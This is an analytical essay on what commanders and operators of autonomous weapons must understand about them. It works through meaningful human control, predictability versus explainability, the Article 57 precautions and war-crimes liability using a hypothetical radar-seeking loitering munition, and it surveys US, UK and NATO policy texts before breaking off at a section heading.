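# What operators of autonomous weapons must understand: capabilities, inner workings and meaningful human control

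## What there is to know about an autonomous weapon

An autonomous weapon system, once activated by a person, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The US Department of Defense and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) use similar definitions, and the definition does not require artificial intelligence. Wood (2026), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, includes both mechanical and computerised devices, both lethal and non-lethal ones, and weapons for use against equipment as well as people. Wood also cautions against reading too much into words such as "select" and "decide". The machine runs a process that ends in an attack when the sensor readings meet certain conditions.

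Many weapons of this kind are decades old. The American Shrike missile and the Israeli Harpy home in on radar signals. Warships carry close-in defences, such as the Phalanx gun, against incoming missiles that leave a crew too little time to respond. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, counted at least 30 countries with human-supervised defensive systems on ships, vehicles or bases, and observed that the systems had raised few questions about their legality.

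Newer weapons of this kind rely on machine learning, in which a program derives its rules from examples. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, describe the South Korean Cheongeom anti-tank missile, whose recognition algorithm reportedly learned from more than 800,000 frames of target images. They point out that this is less than ten hours of film at cinema speed. They also describe a module from the Ukrainian firm TAF Drones that lets a drone finish its attack after jamming cuts its link to the pilot.

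The Cheongeom differs from the Shrike more in opacity than in autonomy. People can see an opaque system's inputs and outputs but cannot follow how it gets from one to the other. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) considers opacity and autonomy separately, then together. If opaque software scanning video for an analyst flags an unarmed man as armed, the analyst can check the footage and discard the alert. But a weapon that used the same software and attacked whatever it flagged would strike the man, perhaps beyond radio range, where nobody could call off the attack.

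Some campaigners define autonomous weapons more narrowly. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016) defines fully autonomous weapons as those that would select and engage targets without meaningful human control. Because this definition rules out control, it makes no sense to ask what an operator must know to control such a weapon. The broader definition leaves that question open and fits better with the finding of UNIDIR (2023), the UN's disarmament research institute, that autonomy is not binary.

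Military writers describe the human role by its place in the "loop" of selecting and attacking targets. With a person in the loop, the machine cannot attack until someone takes part in the decision, for instance by approving the target. A person on the loop watches the machine carry out attacks and can override it. With a person off the loop, nobody can guide or stop the weapon after its release. The last two arrangements are autonomous in the sense given above, but they differ in when the operator needs to know things. The supervisor of a ship's gun has to recognise within seconds that an approaching aircraft is one the gun should not attack. Whoever launches an off-the-loop weapon has to foresee any problems before releasing it. A single weapon can also switch from the first arrangement to the last, as a piloted drone with the TAF module does when jamming starts.

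### Where "meaningful human control" came from

The phrase "meaningful human control" entered the debate in April 2013 with *Killer Robots*, a paper on British policy by the British campaigning organisation Article 36. The organisation shares its name with Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which requires a legal review of each new weapon. Wood credits the phrase to the organisation's Richard Moyes. *Killer Robots* identified an ambiguity in British policy. Ministers had assured Parliament that weapons would always be under human control, but a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note described letting an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors as "only a small technical step" and one that could be lawful. The paper argued that a promise of "human control" rules out almost nothing, because a human sets at least some parameters for any conceivable weapon.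 It called instead for meaningful control over individual attacks, which would require adequate information for operators and planners, a positive human action to start the attack, and accountability for the result.

Under the information requirement, operators and planners need to know about the target area, the mission and the weapon's effects, and why any specific object has come up as a target. Yet for ship defences and sensor-fuzed munitions, which look for targets with their own sensors, the same paper reports that lawful use rests on the operator understanding how the sensor works and controlling where and for how long it runs. This general understanding of the sensor is different from knowing why a particular object has come up as a target.

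The phrase soon travelled without its qualifier. UNIDIR's *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward* noted in 2014 that speakers who dropped "over individual attacks" might mean control over the weapon, over its critical functions, or over attacks. Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, tried to give the idea more content. They began from two premises: that almost everyone rejects a machine applying force with no human control whatsoever, and that a person who presses "fire" whenever a computer prompts it, without understanding, does not exercise control in any real sense. From these they drew up a list of elements:

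- technology that is predictable, reliable and transparent;
- accurate information for the user about the outcome sought, the technology and the context of use;
- timely human action, with the potential for timely intervention;
- accountability to a certain standard.

The knowledge requirements are demanding. The user should understand "the technology and the process that will be applied", and designers should build the system so that people can, if necessary, question it about the goals and reasoning behind its actions.

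A year earlier, Horowitz and Scharre had written a primer for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They started from how armed forces use existing weapons and identified three components of meaningful human control. First, operators make informed, conscious decisions about the use of weapons. This excludes a person who sits in a room and presses a button each time a bulb lights up, but it leaves open what the operator must know. Second, operators have enough information to ensure that their actions are lawful, given what they know about the target, the weapon and the context. The law therefore determines how much information is enough. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics and campaigners, had asked for "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area, and Horowitz and Scharre replied that soldiers have lacked perfect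 awareness since at least the catapult. They also thought that not everyone in the chain needs the complete picture. Third, people design and test the weapon, and train its operators, to ensure effective control. Testers and designers therefore hold part of the knowledge, while training should give operators an understanding of "how the weapon will function in certain environments as well as its limitations".

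That last formula can be read in two ways, as can much of the later literature. Kwik (2022), in *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, reviewed the statements and papers of the preceding years and sorted them into facets, the first of which is "awareness". Awareness informs the choice of weapon and the limits on its use, and together with those limits it makes prediction possible, so the rest of the scheme depends on it. Kwik lists three ways awareness can fail, which are automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking), a lack of situational awareness, and "ignorance of the system". The third covers both a controller who does not understand how the system makes decisions and one who insufficiently appreciates its capabilities. Kwik takes these from different authors, and they are different failings. A controller may know to the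 percentage point how often a weapon hits the wrong target without knowing why, or may fully understand the mechanism and still badly overrate how well the weapon works in rain.

Diplomats at UN talks now use the phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control" instead of "meaningful human control". Wood suggests that some states had come to find the older phrase too politicised, and does not see the change as a rejection of the idea behind it.

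### Three levels of knowledge about one weapon

A hypothetical example, with illustrative figures, makes the two failings easier to keep apart. A loitering munition is a small aircraft that circles over an area until it finds something to dive on. This one flies to a box of ground 20 kilometres on each side and circles there for up to two hours. A receiver picks up radar pulses and measures their frequency, length and spacing, and software compares the measurements with a library of enemy radar types. If the match is close enough and the source lies inside the box, the munition dives and explodes; if two hours pass without a match, it ditches. It has no radio link, so after launch it is off the loop.

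The designer wrote the weapon's matching software and filled its library. The tester flew the weapon on a range and recorded the results. The commander decides to use it in a given attack, and the operator enters the coordinates and launches it. In a small unit, the commander and the operator may be the same person.

*Programming detail* is knowledge of the code, parameters, data and any trained model that produce the weapon's behaviour. Someone with this knowledge can work out whether the software would count any given set of pulse measurements as a match. They can say what happens if the radar switches off mid-dive, because the code specifies it. They may also notice that one library entry has a tolerance wide enough to match the pulses of a common marine radar. But they can't learn from the code how the receiver behaves after a month in a damp container, or what the error rate is in a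 real landscape full of reflections and competing signals.

*Functional understanding* is a simplified but correct account of what the weapon senses, what it treats as a target and why it fails. For the munition it might run: it reacts to radar pulses and to nothing else, it cannot detect people, it attacks anything inside the box whose pulses resemble those on the list, and it can therefore mistake a civilian radar for a military one. The term comes from Moyes. In a podcast by Minor, Moyes and Sohrabi (2021), *Predictability & understanding technology*, he accepted that nobody can expect a user to know every line of code, and compared the weapon to the online platform on which the three were talking, which all of them could use and none of them fully understood. The user should nonetheless be able to state the external conditions that will trigger force. A person with this level of knowledge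 can reason about cases that no manual mentions. They cannot say how often the munition makes its mistakes, or whether one particular signal would fall inside the tolerance, and they would not suspect a bug. (Cognitive scientists use the word differently. In *Explainable Software for Cyber-Physical Systems (ES4CPS)* (2019), a seminar report, a "functional" mental model covers what a robot does, and a "structural" one how it works.)

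The *behaviour envelope* is what the weapon will and will not do, how reliably, and under which conditions. The legal scholar Marco Sassòli sets the requirement at about this level, asking that operators know what the weapon can and cannot do. Suppose the tester flew 200 sorties over dry, open country with no more than five radars transmitting. The munition struck a listed radar in 188 of them, found nothing in eight, and struck some other emitter in four. It never attacked outside the box. A commander can use these results to estimate the risk of wrong strikes and compare it with another weapon's record. If the true rate of wrong strikes is 2 per cent, and one launch does not affect another, 50 launches in the same conditions will produce one wrong strike on average, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 per cent. The results do not show what caused the four errors, so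 it is hard to tell which changes of scene would make such errors more frequent.

If the box were moved to the coast and included a fishing port, the holder of the envelope would see that the trials took place inland and that their figures no longer applied. But they would have no particular reason to worry about the port more than any other difference, such as the sea air. The person with functional understanding would immediately think of the boats' radars. The programmer, given the make of those radars, could say whether they would match. None of the three would know which boats would be transmitting at three in the afternoon or who would be aboard. That is knowledge of the target area, which Article 36 asked for separately in 2013, and understanding the weapon does not provide it.

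The borders between the levels are not sharp. Wood discusses an anti-tank weapon that can tell tanks from cars but not from heavy construction or farming machinery, so a responsible handler keeps it away from building sites and farmland. A list of what the weapon confuses with tanks belongs to the envelope. A handler who also knows that it relies on millimetre-wave radar, engine noise and ground vibration has the beginnings of a functional account, and can easily see that it might also mistake a snowplough for a tank, even if it was never tested on one.

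### When the target description comes from data

In the example so far, the designer can read the code and explain the gist of it to the operator, so programming detail yields functional understanding. This no longer holds if the manufacturer replaces the library with a neural network that has learned from recordings of military and civilian radars. The designer still has every parameter and every recording, but may be unable to say which features of a pulse trigger the network. Moyes gives the example of a system trained to recognise tanks. If nobody knows which features the system uses to identify a tank, its user can say only that it will attack things that look like tanks in some abstract way. The tester can still establish the behaviour envelope by flying the new version 200 times, as with the old one. This is expensive but feasible, whereas a demand for functional understanding of an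 opaque weapon may be impossible to meet.

The terms predictability and explainability mark the same division. Predictability is how well a person can foresee what the weapon will do in a given setting. Explainability is how well the reasons for a particular output can be given in terms a person can follow. *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a UNIDIR study (Holland Michel, 2020), pairs predictability with understandability, which is close to explainability. On this view, a system should do what people expect, and do it for intelligible reasons. Official language often blurs the two. *Through a Glass, Darkly*, a paper on military AI, finds that "transparency" covers explainability, interpretability, understandability, predictability and reliability, so a government that promises transparency has not specified which of these it means.

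A weapon can be predictable without being explainable, or explainable without being predictable. The network version of the munition may be highly predictable over the dry test range, even though no one can explain any of its dives. When the library version flies over the port, an investigator could fully explain a strike on a trawler from the radar pulses the munition detected, but nobody could have predicted the strike without knowing which boats had their radars on.

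*AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) holds that opaque systems always remain somewhat unpredictable, because people can never be completely confident how they will behave in a particular deployment. This is true, but the trawler example shows that people cannot be completely confident about the transparent version of a system either, so the difference between the two must be one of degree. The paper adds that models that come with explanations can be just as opaque in practice as models without them, so attaching an explanation to each output may not solve the problem.

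Predictability also depends partly on things outside the weapon. Roff and Moyes treat it as a property of a technology *in* a setting, and expect a commander to foresee less as the area grows, the time lengthens and the surroundings become more complex. Redrawing the box to leave out the port would make both versions of the munition more predictable without anyone learning more about how either works.

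## What the law of armed conflict requires attackers to know

No treaty specifies how much an operator must understand about how a weapon works. The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, mostly regulates what attackers may strike and how much civilian harm they may expect to cause. States negotiated Additional Protocol I (1977), its main modern text, with artillery and bombers in mind. Lawyers therefore have to infer a duty to know one's weapon, because attackers can obey rules about an attack's effects only if they can foresee those effects to some degree. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), from DKI APCSS, a US defence institute in Hawaii, assigns this duty to commanders, who must be able to reasonably foresee what the weapons they use will do.

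Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021) make the fullest attempt to work out that inference in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a report from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). They derive three conditions from the existing rules. People must be able to foresee reliably whether the weapon's effects would break the law, to operate the weapon within the rules on attacks, and to trace its operation and effects back to the humans responsible. They conclude that using a weapon whose behaviour and effects nobody can sufficiently foresee would most likely be unlawful. They do not specify how much foresight is sufficient, and they ask states to spell out the knowledge they expect of users. The first two conditions concern what the weapon does. Only the third might require evidence from inside the weapon, and an investigator would need that evidence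 more than the operator would.

The United States and Israel, among others, have not ratified the Protocol. As Sari (2026) notes in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, its central rules on attacks, including the duty to verify targets, still bind them as customary law.

### Distinction and proportionality

Under the rule of distinction, attackers may target only combatants, civilians taking a direct part in hostilities, and military objectives. An object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use contributes effectively to military action and its destruction offers a definite military advantage. The Protocol also prohibits indiscriminate attacks, which include attacks with a weapon that nobody can direct at a specific military objective. Whoever launches the radar-seeking munition must therefore be able to foresee what kinds of objects it will strike inside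 the box during its two hours in the air.

Its intended targets make this easier because a military radar is a military objective by nature. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), written for the UN talks on autonomous weapons, rates attacks on such objects as much less risky than attacks on objects that are military only through their use. It gives the example of a civilian bus that carries troops for a time but is carrying civilians again when the weapon strikes. An enemy air-defence radar rarely changes status in this way.

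However, the munition's library contains pulse patterns, not legal categories, so the attacker has to know how often a matching pattern comes from something that is not a lawful target. The behaviour envelope gives this rate for dry, open country, where 188 of the 192 strikes hit a listed radar, but not for the fishing port. A commander who takes the limits of the trials seriously will hold back or ask for new trials, and to that extent the envelope is enough for compliance. This depends on the commander recognising that the port differs in a way that matters, and functional understanding helps with that.

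The law also does not specify whether four wrong strikes in 192 is an acceptable record. NATO doctrine, as Sari quotes it, requires "reasonable certainty" that a target is a valid military objective, but gives no percentage.

The ICRC asks for more when a weapon is opaque. Its position paper, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), warns that opaque functioning can prevent users from "understanding, predicting or explaining" what the system does, and that the resulting lack of control may make the weapon indiscriminate by nature. The treaty rule does not group these abilities together. To direct a weapon at a military objective and limit its effects, the user has to predict what it will do, and a neural network that stays fixed after launch may be predictable enough without being explainable. The ICRC's concern is well founded in its own example, a system whose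 functioning changes after activation, because earlier trials no longer show how the weapon will behave. For other systems, requiring explanation as well as prediction depends on a further premise, that without an explanation nobody can tell where the predictions will stop holding.

Proportionality prohibits an attack when the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage anticipated. The attacker must therefore forecast both the harm and the advantage. The envelope includes the weapon's chance of finding and hitting a listed radar, which bears on the advantage, and the size of the explosion, which bears on the harm, but not who will be nearby. To estimate that, a pilot attacking one known radar has to study only one place. The munition's box covers 400 square kilometres, and a mobile radar in it may have parked beside a clinic an hour after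 launch. The ICRC's position paper concludes that commanders must ensure the lawfulness of "any and all possible strikes" over the whole area and period, allowing for reasonably foreseeable changes. A commander can do this for a small box in a desert, but it may be impossible for a large box containing villages, however well the commander knows the weapon.

### Article 57, duty by duty

Article 57 turns these principles into duties for attackers. It opens with a duty of constant care to spare civilians in all military operations, including movements and manoeuvres as well as attacks. Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, reports how the lawyers Chris Jenks and Rain Liivoja apply this duty to an autonomous aircraft. They say it should be able to stay clear of civilian air traffic and should not crash into civilian property when it loses its link to the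 operator. The munition poses a similar problem when it finds no target and ditches. Its users have to foresee where it will come down and whether the warhead will still be live. The tester could have recorded both in the eight sorties that found no target, so the envelope is sufficient here.

Those who plan or decide upon an attack must do "everything feasible to verify" that the objectives are military. A crew attacking a radar it has already located can check that radar first, but the operator of an autonomous munition has chosen only a category of target and an area, and doesn't know the actual target until the munition dives. The ICRC's position is that people must determine whether every possible strike would be lawful before they activate the weapon. Sari disagrees, arguing that the duty has four elements: gathering information, assessing its reliability, classifying the target in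 law, and singling out the individual person or object. On this analysis, the duty applies to the specific person or object selected for attack, so it continues until that target has been identified and can't be fully discharged at launch.

Under Sari's scheme, the planners would make the legal classification by deciding that radars of the listed types are military objectives, and the munition's receiver and software would gather the pulses and single out one emitter. The humans would then mainly need to know how reliable the machine is, since they rely on it to complete a check that the law requires of them. A record of its errors under stated conditions is evidence of that reliability. On the ICRC's view, by contrast, a commander must approve every possible strike in advance and so needs to imagine what could trigger one. A list of hits and misses is a poor guide to triggers that never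 appeared in the trials.

Attackers must also take feasible precautions in choosing the means and methods of attack, so as to avoid or at least minimise incidental civilian harm. To compare means, a commander needs to know their error rates. If a crewed aircraft with a guided missile is available and could destroy the same radar at a lower risk to civilians, the commander should prefer it. Choosing a method can also depend on knowing how the weapon works. A commander who knows that the munition responds only to radar pulses can consider launching it when the fishing fleet is moored with its radars switched off, an option the commander would not have found from the trial results.

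An attacker must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. Jensen accepts that some attacks, such as a missile launch, cannot be recalled once under way, but also writes that all autonomous weapons must be able to cancel or suspend an attack on evidence from outside or from their own sensors. Read literally, the second statement would rule out a munition that has no radio link and cannot break off its own dive. That is hard to reconcile with the long acceptance of shells and missiles, which also cannot be recalled. However, the munition takes longer than a shell to reach its target, and an attacker who gives up the ability to cancel for two hours has to foresee what could change in that time.

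Where several military objectives offer a similar advantage, Article 57 requires attackers to choose the one where an attack is likely to endanger civilians least. If two listed radars are transmitting, one on a hilltop and one in a village, a munition that dives on the stronger signal may dive on the one in the village. Its users need to know what rule it uses to choose, or at least to have seen what it does when several radars transmit at once. Jensen thinks the legal review of a weapon would probably have to assess whether the weapon can make such choices correctly.

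### What a reasonable commander would have found out

The word "feasible" limits most of these duties, but the Protocol does not define it. A later treaty on mines and booby-traps defines feasible precautions as those that are "practicable or practically possible" given the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. Britain adopted the same meaning when it ratified the Protocol, and added that commanders have to base their decisions on the information reasonably available to them at the relevant time.

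Courts likewise judge an attacker's decision without hindsight. In 1948 an American military tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted the German general Lothar Rendulic over his destruction of northern Norway. The danger he feared from Soviet forces never came, but the tribunal found that, given what he knew, he could honestly have believed in it. The Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal applied a stricter standard in its 2003 judgment on Stanislav Galić, who had commanded the Bosnian Serb forces around Sarajevo. It asked what a "reasonably well-informed person" in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the information available, would have expected. An attacker's honest ignorance does not meet this standard if a reasonable officer would have been better informed.

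In 1999 NATO aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which had been mistaken for a Yugoslav arms agency. The bombing raised the question of how far one person may rely on another's information. A committee advising the same tribunal's prosecutor said in 2000 that commanders must set up an effective system for collecting and evaluating information about targets. But it did not hold the aircrew responsible for being given the wrong target, and it advised against pursuing senior leaders because officials of another agency had misinformed them.

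The same reasoning applies to two commanders who each launch the munition over the fishing port. The first does not open the manual, and so does not learn that all trials took place inland. The second reads it and asks the weapon's technical staff about marine radars. They wrongly assure the commander that the software rejects them, because nobody noticed that the tolerance was too wide. Both launches hit a trawler. The first commander failed to use available information, which is itself a breach of the duty to take feasible precautions. The second made a reasonable enquiry and relied on the answer. If anyone was at fault in the second case, it was someone who set or checked the tolerance.

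What is feasible also varies with time and rank. A headquarters planning a strike for next week can ask for the trial data and commission further tests, while a lieutenant under fire can consult a card listing the weapon's known identification errors. Studying source code would rarely be practicable for either, so a general duty on users to know programming detail is difficult to derive from Article 57. A duty to ask what might cause a mistaken strike is much easier to defend, because asking takes little effort and the answer can change the plan.

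### Who has to make the judgement

All of this assumes that people carry out the assessments, but Jensen denies that the law requires them to. On his reading, Article 57 prescribes an analysis that somebody or something must complete, and a machine may one day do it as well as a person or better. The text does not mention human judgement. States have not agreed that the law requires it, although Greece and Germany support some degree of human control. Jensen relies heavily on a 2019 speech by Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's general counsel, who saw nothing "intrinsically valuable" in operating a weapon by hand and argued that human control is only a means of protecting civilians. JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* (2026) quotes the legal scholar Tim McFarland, who similarly finds no rule that necessarily precludes "a degree of reliance on machines".

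The ICRC reads the same words differently. In its view, "those who plan or decide upon an attack" under Article 57 must themselves determine whether the attack is lawful and remain accountable for that judgment, and they cannot delegate it to a machine process. It also argues that a generalised target profile cannot capture whether civilian harm is "excessive", because that depends on the particular situation. Jensen quotes the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian on the same difficulty: a learning system needs precisely labelled examples, but the legal terms may be vague by design. Jensen replies that this is an obstacle for engineers and does not make the weapons unlawful. If a machine cannot apply the rule, a state may not field it for that purpose.

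The ICRC's reading fits the wording of the rules better. The delegates of 1977 plainly had people in mind, and Jensen's remark that those who execute attacks include "an autonomous weapons system" is hard to reconcile with the fact that a weapon cannot bear legal responsibility. Jensen's case is stronger on the purpose of the rules, since a villager gains nothing from a human assessment that is worse than a machine's. Boulanin and colleagues trace much of the wider disagreement to whether the law is concerned only with effects or also requires people to make evaluations. The choice makes little difference for the munition, which only matches pulses, so people have to weigh civilian harm before launch on either view. It would matter more for a weapon that estimated civilian harm itself. Under Jensen's approach, its user would mainly need proof that the estimates were good, whereas the ICRC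 would expect the user to make the assessment.

The phrase "those who plan or decide" raises a second dispute, over rank. At the negotiating conference, the Swiss delegation objected that it might burden junior officers with their superiors' decisions, and several other delegations agreed. According to the official commentary of 1987, which Jensen quotes, most delegations wanted a single provision that would also cover close combat, where low-ranking officers may have to make grave decisions. The high command must therefore, according to the commentary, instruct its personnel well enough that even those of low rank can act correctly. An army that issues the munition thus has a legal duty to teach operators what it does, rather than relying on their curiosity.

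Jensen reads the phrase as covering local, operational and strategic commanders, and even the people who develop, review and approve a weapon. He borrows an example from the legal scholar Merel Ekelhof, in which an F-16 pilot flies to a target that is hidden by cloud and has been approved by a targeting cell with its own lawyer. The pilot has neither gathered the intelligence nor made the legal analysis, and relies on superiors, the aircraft's computer and the bomb's guidance. Armed forces accept this as ordinary practice. Ekelhof concludes that control in military operations is already distributed, and Jensen concludes that autonomous weapons leave no gap in accountability. Jensen's conclusion goes too far. The example shows that a pilot may lawfully rely on others when somebody in the chain has examined that particular target, but nobody has examined the particular target that the munition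 attacks.

Lena Trabucco's three 2025 articles in *International Law Studies* develop the idea of distributed control more systematically, with one each on developers, commanders and system operators. Her summary for Just Security, *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons*, describes human control as a chain of judgements made over a weapon's whole life. Developers choose the training data and design the operator's display, and a poor choice at that stage can make the weapon systematically misidentify targets. Commanders decide whether to deploy the weapon, and they limit where, when and against which targets it can be used. They need a thorough understanding of the risks, including how the system may fail under specific conditions, and technical experts can supply it. Trabucco argues that commanders need not be able to code, just as nobody expects them to understand the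 physics of bullets or bombs in depth.

In Trabucco's account, operators have the functions of guiding the system, observing it and terminating an engagement that is going wrong. She considers their role limited, and in some ways the smallest of the three groups'. Fatigue, overload and the machine's speed can make a right of override useless in practice. The munition is an extreme case because its operator can perform none of these functions after launch. Trabucco's comparison with bombs is also limited, because experts can turn the physics of a bomb into a table of safe distances that holds almost anywhere, whereas for a trained network they may have only the results of trials in particular places.

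### When a mistaken strike is a crime

A state is responsible for a breach of Article 57. To convict an individual of a war crime, a court must also find a guilty state of mind, which depends partly on what the operator knew. The Protocol treats attacks on civilians as a grave breach if the attacker acts "wilfully" and causes death or serious injury. The Rome Statute, which governs the International Criminal Court, covers "intentionally directing" attacks against civilians or civilian objects. Sari quotes that court's 2019 judgment on the Congolese commander Bosco Ntaganda, which described directing an attack as "selecting the intended target and deciding on the attack". An operator who launches the munition against military radars and hits a trawler has decided on an attack but did not select the trawler as the intended target. If the operator had no idea that the software confuses marine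 radars with military ones, the operator lacked both intent and knowledge and did not commit a war crime of this kind.

Whether recklessness is enough depends on the court. A reckless person knowingly takes a serious and unjustified risk. The 1987 commentary includes recklessness within "wilfully" but excludes ordinary negligence and lack of foresight, and the Yugoslavia tribunal followed that reading in *Galić*. The Rome Statute's general rule is stricter, requiring that a person mean to cause a consequence or be aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". In 2009, International Criminal Court judges held in the case of Jean-Pierre Bemba, a former Congolese vice-president, that this rule excludes recklessness. Lawyers still dispute how the general rule applies to particular war crimes.

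An attacker who knows a weapon's error rate is not reckless merely for using it. Every weapon goes astray sometimes, and a 2 per cent risk of a wrong strike in open country may be well justified if the radar is important and the alternatives are worse. But if the attacker launches the same munition over the port, knowing that marine radars set it off, the risk is high, specific and avoidable. A court applying the *Galić* standard could well call that reckless, and might even infer that the attacker was content to hit the boats. The error rate may also be uncertain. *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) questions what failure rates in targeting mean when human and machine errors have become difficult to separate.

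The stricter standard can look odd when applied to a large number of launches. A general who orders 500 launches at a 2 per cent error rate can expect about ten wrong strikes. The chance of none is roughly one in 24,000, so the general is almost certain that something unlawful to target will be hit. But this does not mean that the general intends to attack civilians, just as a commander who knows that some bombs in a long campaign will miss does not intend to attack them. The crime concerns where a given attack is directed, and a wrong strike remains unlikely in each of the 500. The expected errors matter more for the duty to take precautions, because after the first few mistakes it becomes unreasonable to continue without finding out what caused them.

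The opacity of an autonomous weapon has more effect on what its operators can foresee than on whether their intent can be proved. Lieber Institute's *Legal Accountability for AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons* argues that inscrutable algorithms make intent or negligence very hard to prove, and GIGA, a German research institute, argues that no single person understands or controls such a system well enough to be culpable. These arguments are only partly right, because intent depends on what the accused believed and wanted, and messages, orders and briefing notes can reveal that even if nobody can read the network. But if nobody could have known that the munition would strike trawlers, nobody was reckless about it. The criminal law therefore gives operators an incentive to avoid learning about a weapon's failures, since knowing more exposes them to more liability. Military discipline can offset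 this incentive. Jensen cites Laura Dickinson's argument for administrative accountability, through inquiries and sanctions that do not depend on proving criminal intent.

Command responsibility may not close the remaining gap. Under the Rome Statute, a military commander is liable for crimes by forces under his or her effective control if the commander knew or "should have known" of them and failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. This standard can penalise a failure to enquire, but the doctrine presupposes a superior, a subordinate and a crime. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility* (Buchan and Tsagourias, 2020) therefore devotes a separate part of its analysis to whether a superior-subordinate relationship exists. On the conventional view, a munition is not a subordinate. If the operator who launched it lacked the necessary state of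 mind, there may be no crime for the commander to answer for. The duty to enquire also covers only what the troops are doing, so a commander who never asked how the munition behaves near boats may have breached Article 57 without committing a war crime.

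## What governments and international bodies ask operators to understand

The law of armed conflict leaves open how much attackers must know about their weapons, and governments have partly filled the gap with directives, principles and declarations. Most of these texts require somebody to "understand" an autonomous weapon or the AI inside it, but hardly any define the word. How much a text demands depends on who has to understand the weapon, and on whether they have to understand its controls, capabilities, workings or effects. Drafters often identify these people with vague phrases such as "relevant personnel".

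### The American directive

The US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, in November 2012 and reissued it in January 2023. Its central rule is that the design of these weapons must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of ...". It also requires the interface between the person and the machine to be "readily understandable to trained operators", give feedback on the system's status and offer clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Because this requirement applies only to the interface, the radar-seeking munition could easily meet it. Its interface has a field for coordinates and a launch control, and an operator could understand both without suspecting that the weapon attacks trawlers.

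The directive requires the armed services to set up training, doctrine and procedures, and to review them periodically, so that operators and commanders understand the "functioning, capabilities, and limitations" of a system's autonomy in realistic operational conditions, including what an adversary might do to it. Capabilities and limitations together make up the behaviour envelope. The directive does not define "functioning", which could mean how the weapon works or only how it performs. How it works is the better reading, because "capabilities" and "limitations" already cover how it performs. The directive therefore seems to require both operators and commanders to have some understanding of how the weapon works as well as of its behaviour envelope, though it does not require them to know the code.

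The 2023 version also ties the directive to the ethical principles for AI that the department adopted in February 2020. The "traceable" principle requires relevant personnel to have an appropriate understanding of "the technology, development processes, and operational methods" behind an AI capability, and requires the methods, data sources and documentation to be open to audit. Similarly, under the revised directive, technologies and data sources should be transparent to relevant personnel, who should be able to audit and explain them. Both provisions concern a system's workings, but neither identifies the relevant personnel. They plainly include an engineer who checks the recordings used to train the munition's network, but may not include the lieutenant who launches the munition.

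The directive binds the department's own staff, and the department can change it without asking Congress because it is not a statute. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. The second review includes a check that operators and commanders have adequate training in how the autonomy works. Exceptions include weapons that defend ships or bases under an operator's supervision. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the senior review when a military need is urgent, but not the legal review. Operators are therefore most likely to receive a new weapon without the training check in wartime, when they also have the least time to learn about it.

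### Britain, NATO and the 2023 declarations

Britain's Ministry of Defence published five principles for military AI in *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022). The third, "understanding", requires relevant individuals to appropriately understand AI-enabled systems and their outputs, and designers to build in the means for them to do so. The ministry says in its commentary that the necessary level of understanding depends on the person's role and the system. It may include the general characteristics of AI, the system's purpose, the environments in which people should and should not use it, its performance and the ways it can fail. Most of these items belong to the behaviour envelope, though an account of how a system fails can go beyond it if it covers causes as well as symptoms.

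In the commentary, the ministry also concedes that some machine-learning systems are hard to explain fully. It says it must be able to audit "either the systems or their outputs", to a level that satisfies those formally responsible. For the version of the munition with a neural network, the "or" means that auditors could examine the results of its 200 test flights and leave the network itself unexplained. The British principle therefore permits opaque weapons, provided that somebody accountable finds the evidence of their behaviour good enough. Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2024), later turned the principles into internal rules that defence staff must follow when they develop and use AI.

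NATO adopted its own principles in 2021 and kept them when it revised its AI strategy in 2024. One is headed "Explainability and Traceability", but it commits the allies only to AI applications that are "appropriately understandable and transparent", partly through verification, assessment and validation by NATO or by individual members. Those procedures mainly establish what a system does. The principle also does not specify who should be able to understand the system. If one ally's laboratory validates a weapon and another ally's soldiers use it, the laboratory's understanding might satisfy the wording.

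The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy calls on endorsing states to train personnel who use military AI, or approve its use, so that they "sufficiently understand the capabilities and limitations of those systems". The training is meant to help them take account of context in their judgements and to reduce automation bias. A separate provision says that methods, data sources, design procedures and documentation should be transparent to and auditable by relevant defence personnel. The United States launched the declaration in February 2023 and released a revised text that November. More than 50 states have endorsed it, but it is not legally binding.

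This provision on training omits the word "functioning", which appears in the American directive. The reason may simply be that the declaration covers all military uses of AI, including logistics and maintenance, where a user rarely needs to know how the software reaches its answer. Still, a state could honour the declaration by teaching its operators only the behaviour envelope.

In a 2023 resolution on lethal autonomous weapons, the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, whose members come from national parliaments, called for "sufficient knowledge and understanding" of the weapon. The phrase could cover both how often the weapon makes errors and why it makes them, though this may read too much into a common pairing of words. The resolution does not bind the Council's member states.

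### Explaining an effect and explaining code

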